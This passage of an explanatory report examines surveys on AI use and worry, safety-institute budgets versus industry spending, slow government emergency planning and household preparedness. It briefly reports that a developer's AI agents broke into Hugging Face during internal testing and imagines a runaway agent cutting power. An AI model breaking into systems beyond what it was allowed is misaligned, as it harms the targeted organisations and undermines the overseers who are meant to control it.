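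Comparisons between countries, however, show little connection between how much people use AI and how they feel about it. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports high levels of worry in Western countries. Among the 37 countries, worry was highest in the United States, at 74% of those who had heard of AI, followed by the Netherlands at 67% and Canada at 64%, according to Punto Informatico's *Gli americani hanno paura dell'AI, ma la usano*. Use is fairly high in these countries, but it is even higher in Singapore, where 77% expect AI to help their country. In Vietnam, only 12% use AI daily, but 91% expect it to help.

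Changes over time do not suggest that use is calming people either. Quinnipiac asked Americans similar questions in April 2025 and in spring 2026:

| Quinnipiac poll of US adults | April 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI for research | 37% | 51% |
| Have never used AI | 33% | 27% |
| Say AI does more harm than good in daily life | 44% | 55% |
| Expect AI to reduce the number of jobs | 56% | 70% |

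Use and pessimism rose together, while trust in AI's answers barely changed. Use and pessimism have also risen over a longer period. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 37% of Americans told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The share is now 52%, according to Realtid's *AI skulle vinna världen, istället växer misstron*. Elsewhere the trend is less consistent. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that between 2022 and 2025 people in many countries became more likely to think AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks. But in 2026, that view became less common in 17 of the 28 countries with comparable results, according to Ipsos' *AI Monitor 2026*.

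These surveys mostly ask about AI in general, so people who say they are worried may be thinking of their jobs. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) identifies jobs as a common source of pessimism in a separate 37-country survey by Pew. A daily user could feel relaxed about chatbots and still fear an AI-assisted attack on the power grid.

### Why the correlation does not show complacency

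Even a strong link between frequent use and low worry would not show that one caused the other. Pablo Diego-Rosell of Gallup calls whether one causes the other the survey's biggest unanswered question. In *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026), he says that experience might make people more comfortable with AI, or that people who already trust it might use it more.

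The second possibility is enough to produce a large gap. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, 700 are worried about AI and 300 are not. Worried people are more reluctant to use it, so 20% of them use it daily, compared with 40% of the others. Of the town's 260 daily users, 140 (54%) are worried, compared with 560 (76%) of the other 740 adults. Daily users are much less likely to be worried, even though using AI has not changed anyone's mind.

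A third factor could also affect both how much people use AI and how much they worry about it. Someone whose employer provides good AI tools and whose job seems safe has reason to use AI and to feel relaxed about it. A document translator may use it just as often but feel much less relaxed.

An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could ask a group of non-users how much they worry about serious risks, give half of them a free subscription and some help getting started, and ask everyone again six months later. If worry fell only among those with the subscription, use would be the likely cause. A survey that followed the same people for several years would provide weaker evidence than an experiment, but much better evidence than a single poll.

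### What users notice and miss

A more specific worry is that daily use teaches people about the wrong dangers. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, April 2026) reports a relevant study of 960 American adults, recruited online in August 2025. Each participant read a short story about everyday AI use, mostly involving an invented chatbot called Waso. In one story, the user asks for a recipe for a friend with a nut allergy. Half the participants had to say what could go wrong, while the others learned what did go wrong (the recipe contained nuts) and judged how likely that was in real life.

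When asked to imagine a failure, participants mostly thought of ones they could see on the screen. Poor output came up in 28% of answers and made-up information in 27%. Participants rarely mentioned malicious use or the way developers collect and use data. They also tended to rate physical harm as less likely than other harms, which may be accurate, since it is the least common kind in published incidents.

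Most people who did not use AI had negative views of its abilities and effects, while both casual and proficient users had overwhelmingly positive views. When participants explained their opinion of AI's effects, 43% of the answers were entirely positive.

The sample limits what the study can show about the public. Ninety-three per cent of participants already used AI, probably because the recruitment notice mentioned it, so the study included only about 60 non-users. Only about 20 people received each version of a story. Most of the stories also cast participants as the user, which may have discouraged them from thinking about malicious use, and they were about everyday chatbots rather than agents that break into computers.

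Still, the main finding is plausible and matters for preparedness. Someone who catches a chatbot inventing a court case learns to check its answers, but not what the developer's agents are doing in an internal test. No customer could have noticed the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Whether or not daily experience makes people calmer, it may therefore be a poor guide to the dangers that emergency planners must consider.

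Li and colleagues also discuss two earlier studies. In one, people who used AI more often trusted it more and saw less risk in it. In the other, people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks, while those who had used it tended to recognise its benefits. If both results hold more widely, using AI and knowing about it may affect perceived risk in opposite directions.

Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026) found that people who had heard or read more about AI often had more trust in foreign regulators. In Sri Lanka, 76% of those who had heard a lot trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% of those who had heard less. This is partly because less informed people more often said they were unsure.

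Enthusiastic users of AI can still want governments to deal with its harms. Li and colleagues asked participants, most of whom liked AI, to say in their own words who should deal with its potential harms. Of these participants, 49% named governments or regulators, 47% named AI companies, and only 12% named users.

### What companies and governments spend

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a count made after their first-quarter results. Britain's AI Security Institute has roughly $80 million a year, and its American counterpart, CAISI, has about $10 million. The companies' planned spending is about 8,000 times the two bodies' combined budget.

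The ratio compares two different kinds of spending. Capital spending pays for buildings, chips and other equipment that last for years, and some of it, such as Amazon's spending on warehouses, is not mainly for AI. The institutes' money goes largely on expert staff and the computing they need. A model that runs in 20 data centres doesn't need 20 times as much testing as one that runs in one, so there is no reason to expect the two sums to grow together.

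The public side of the ratio also leaves out the EU's AI Office, the testers in other countries, the cyber agencies that would respond to an attack, and the new money in Britain's autumn Budget. The companies' own safety work is missing too. Including all this would make the ratio much smaller, but public testing would probably still look cheap by the industry's standards.

A draft bill in Congress would give CAISI $100 million a year, which would cut the ratio of the four companies' spending to CAISI's budget to about 4,000 to one. Governments would have a hard time arguing against such testing on cost alone.

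More money would not solve every problem, though. The British institute briefly lost access to American models despite its budget, and South Korea's institute had no procedure for testing a Korean model before release. To judge whether a government spends enough, one would have to know whether its testers can examine each important model in time and whether anyone can act on what they find.

### Why planning is slow

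China has a public that is optimistic about AI and a government that has planned for its dangers, which is evidence against the idea that public enjoyment of AI holds back planning. In the Gallup survey, 93% of Chinese respondents expected AI to help people in their country. The government put AI security into its national emergency plan in 2025, and officials have broad powers to stop a dangerous system. The United States has the most worried public of the 37 countries and no federal law that makes developers report dangerous incidents. The comparison is crude, because China's powers come from a general emergency law and its leaders do not face competitive elections. South Korea, however, is a democracy with a national AI law in force, and its people were among the least concerned in Pew's 2025 survey.

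Low electoral priority is a more convincing explanation than public enjoyment of AI, at least in democracies. American voters had no obvious way to act on their worry in November, which could explain why politicians avoid measures that cost money or annoy powerful companies. It is a weaker explanation for why they would neglect cheap measures such as choosing a lead agency, because officials have prepared for pandemics and floods even though few people vote on stockpiles or flood exercises.

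The evidence of lobbying's influence is clearer. The former CISA official Michael Garcia described its effect in Washington, and the EU postponed some of the AI Act's duties after companies complained, but not the duties on makers of general-purpose models. Lobbying probably helps explain why legal duties on developers are weak or late. It is unlikely to explain the lack of an emergency telephone number, because no company has much to gain from that.

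Fear of losing the AI race directly affects policy in Washington, where Trump cited the country's lead when he rejected a longer review of new models. China is in the same race but still limited the use of the OpenClaw agent in state bodies. Britain, which has less of a lead to lose, gave a different reason for refusing a shutdown power. Many governments may be motivated more by hope of economic growth. Husan Chahal, who studies AI risk at the National Bureau of Asian Research, told Cave that many governments, especially in Asia, treat AI mainly as a tool for economic development. She added that they may still be concerned about catastrophic risks but give them less prominence in policy. This is an informed opinion rather than a measurement, but it would help explain why countries with no frontier developer have also been slow to prepare.

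Uncertainty about the risk is a real obstacle for any government that ranks emergencies by likelihood. If it were the main obstacle, a clear demonstration of the danger should speed up preparations, and to some extent it did. American, British and Australian officials all announced new measures in the months after the July attack on Hugging Face became public. These measures also followed resignations, alarming polls and, in Australia, a breach of the government's own website, so the Hugging Face attack does not explain them all by itself. Most of them are still only promises. Uncertainty also did not stop British planners from preparing for a disease that nobody has identified.

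Governments rely on companies for information, which makes the uncertainty worse. Australia, for example, waited a long time for news of the Medicare breach. A government that doesn't know how many near misses there have been will find it hard to justify urgent measures, including a law requiring companies to report them, so it remains uninformed. This seems the best explanation for weak detection. Governments could address it by passing a reporting law, which would give them better evidence for every later decision.

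None of these explanations accounts well for the simplest omissions, such as the lack of a contact list or of a rehearsed decision about who takes charge. The most likely reason is that nobody has been assigned the work. Mengesha and colleagues found that no British body was responsible for working out what each department would have to do in a sudden AI emergency. Without such a body, the work can remain undone even if ministers are worried, voters approve and companies do not object.

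### What households should do

Several governments already tell people how to prepare for emergencies. Sweden sent every household a brochure on crisis and war in 2018 and an updated one in late 2024. The British government's Prepare website recommends keeping water, food that needs no cooking, a torch and a battery or wind-up radio at home. In 2025 the European Commission called for households to be able to manage by themselves for at least 72 hours.

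Most of this advice would work just as well if an AI system caused the emergency. A family in a blackout needs light and drinking water whether a storm, a foreign army or a runaway AI agent cut the power. Emergency alerts on phones could also carry instructions if the networks were still running. It is not clear whether any government has issued household advice specifically for an AI emergency.

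People increasingly get their information through AI. In the United States, 12% use it for news each week, according to ECO, and 20% told Quinnipiac that they seek medical advice from it. In an emergency, some of them would ask a chatbot what to do. The chatbot might be offline because the authorities had shut down the data centre, or it might give confident answers based on old information. Advice written before an emergency could tell people which radio station or official website to use instead.

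The second is that AI can imitate the people giving instructions. A caller could sound like a relative asking for money, and a video could show a minister telling everyone to leave a city. The Swedish brochure sets a useful precedent for wartime by telling readers in advance that any message saying resistance has ended is false. A government could similarly announce that it will never ask for passwords or money in an emergency alert, and that it will repeat every evacuation order on a named broadcaster.

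Households could, for example, keep important phone numbers on paper, have some cash, and agree on a question that only family members can answer. People who let an AI agent manage their email or bank account should also know how to withdraw its access. These precautions also help against ordinary fraud and power cuts, so a government could recommend them without claiming that an AI catastrophe is likely.

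A separate leaflet about AI emergencies might cause alarm, as officials may fear, especially if it described dangers households could do nothing about. Adding a paragraph to existing advice would be cheaper and less alarming, and people who use AI every day would probably find it easy to understand.
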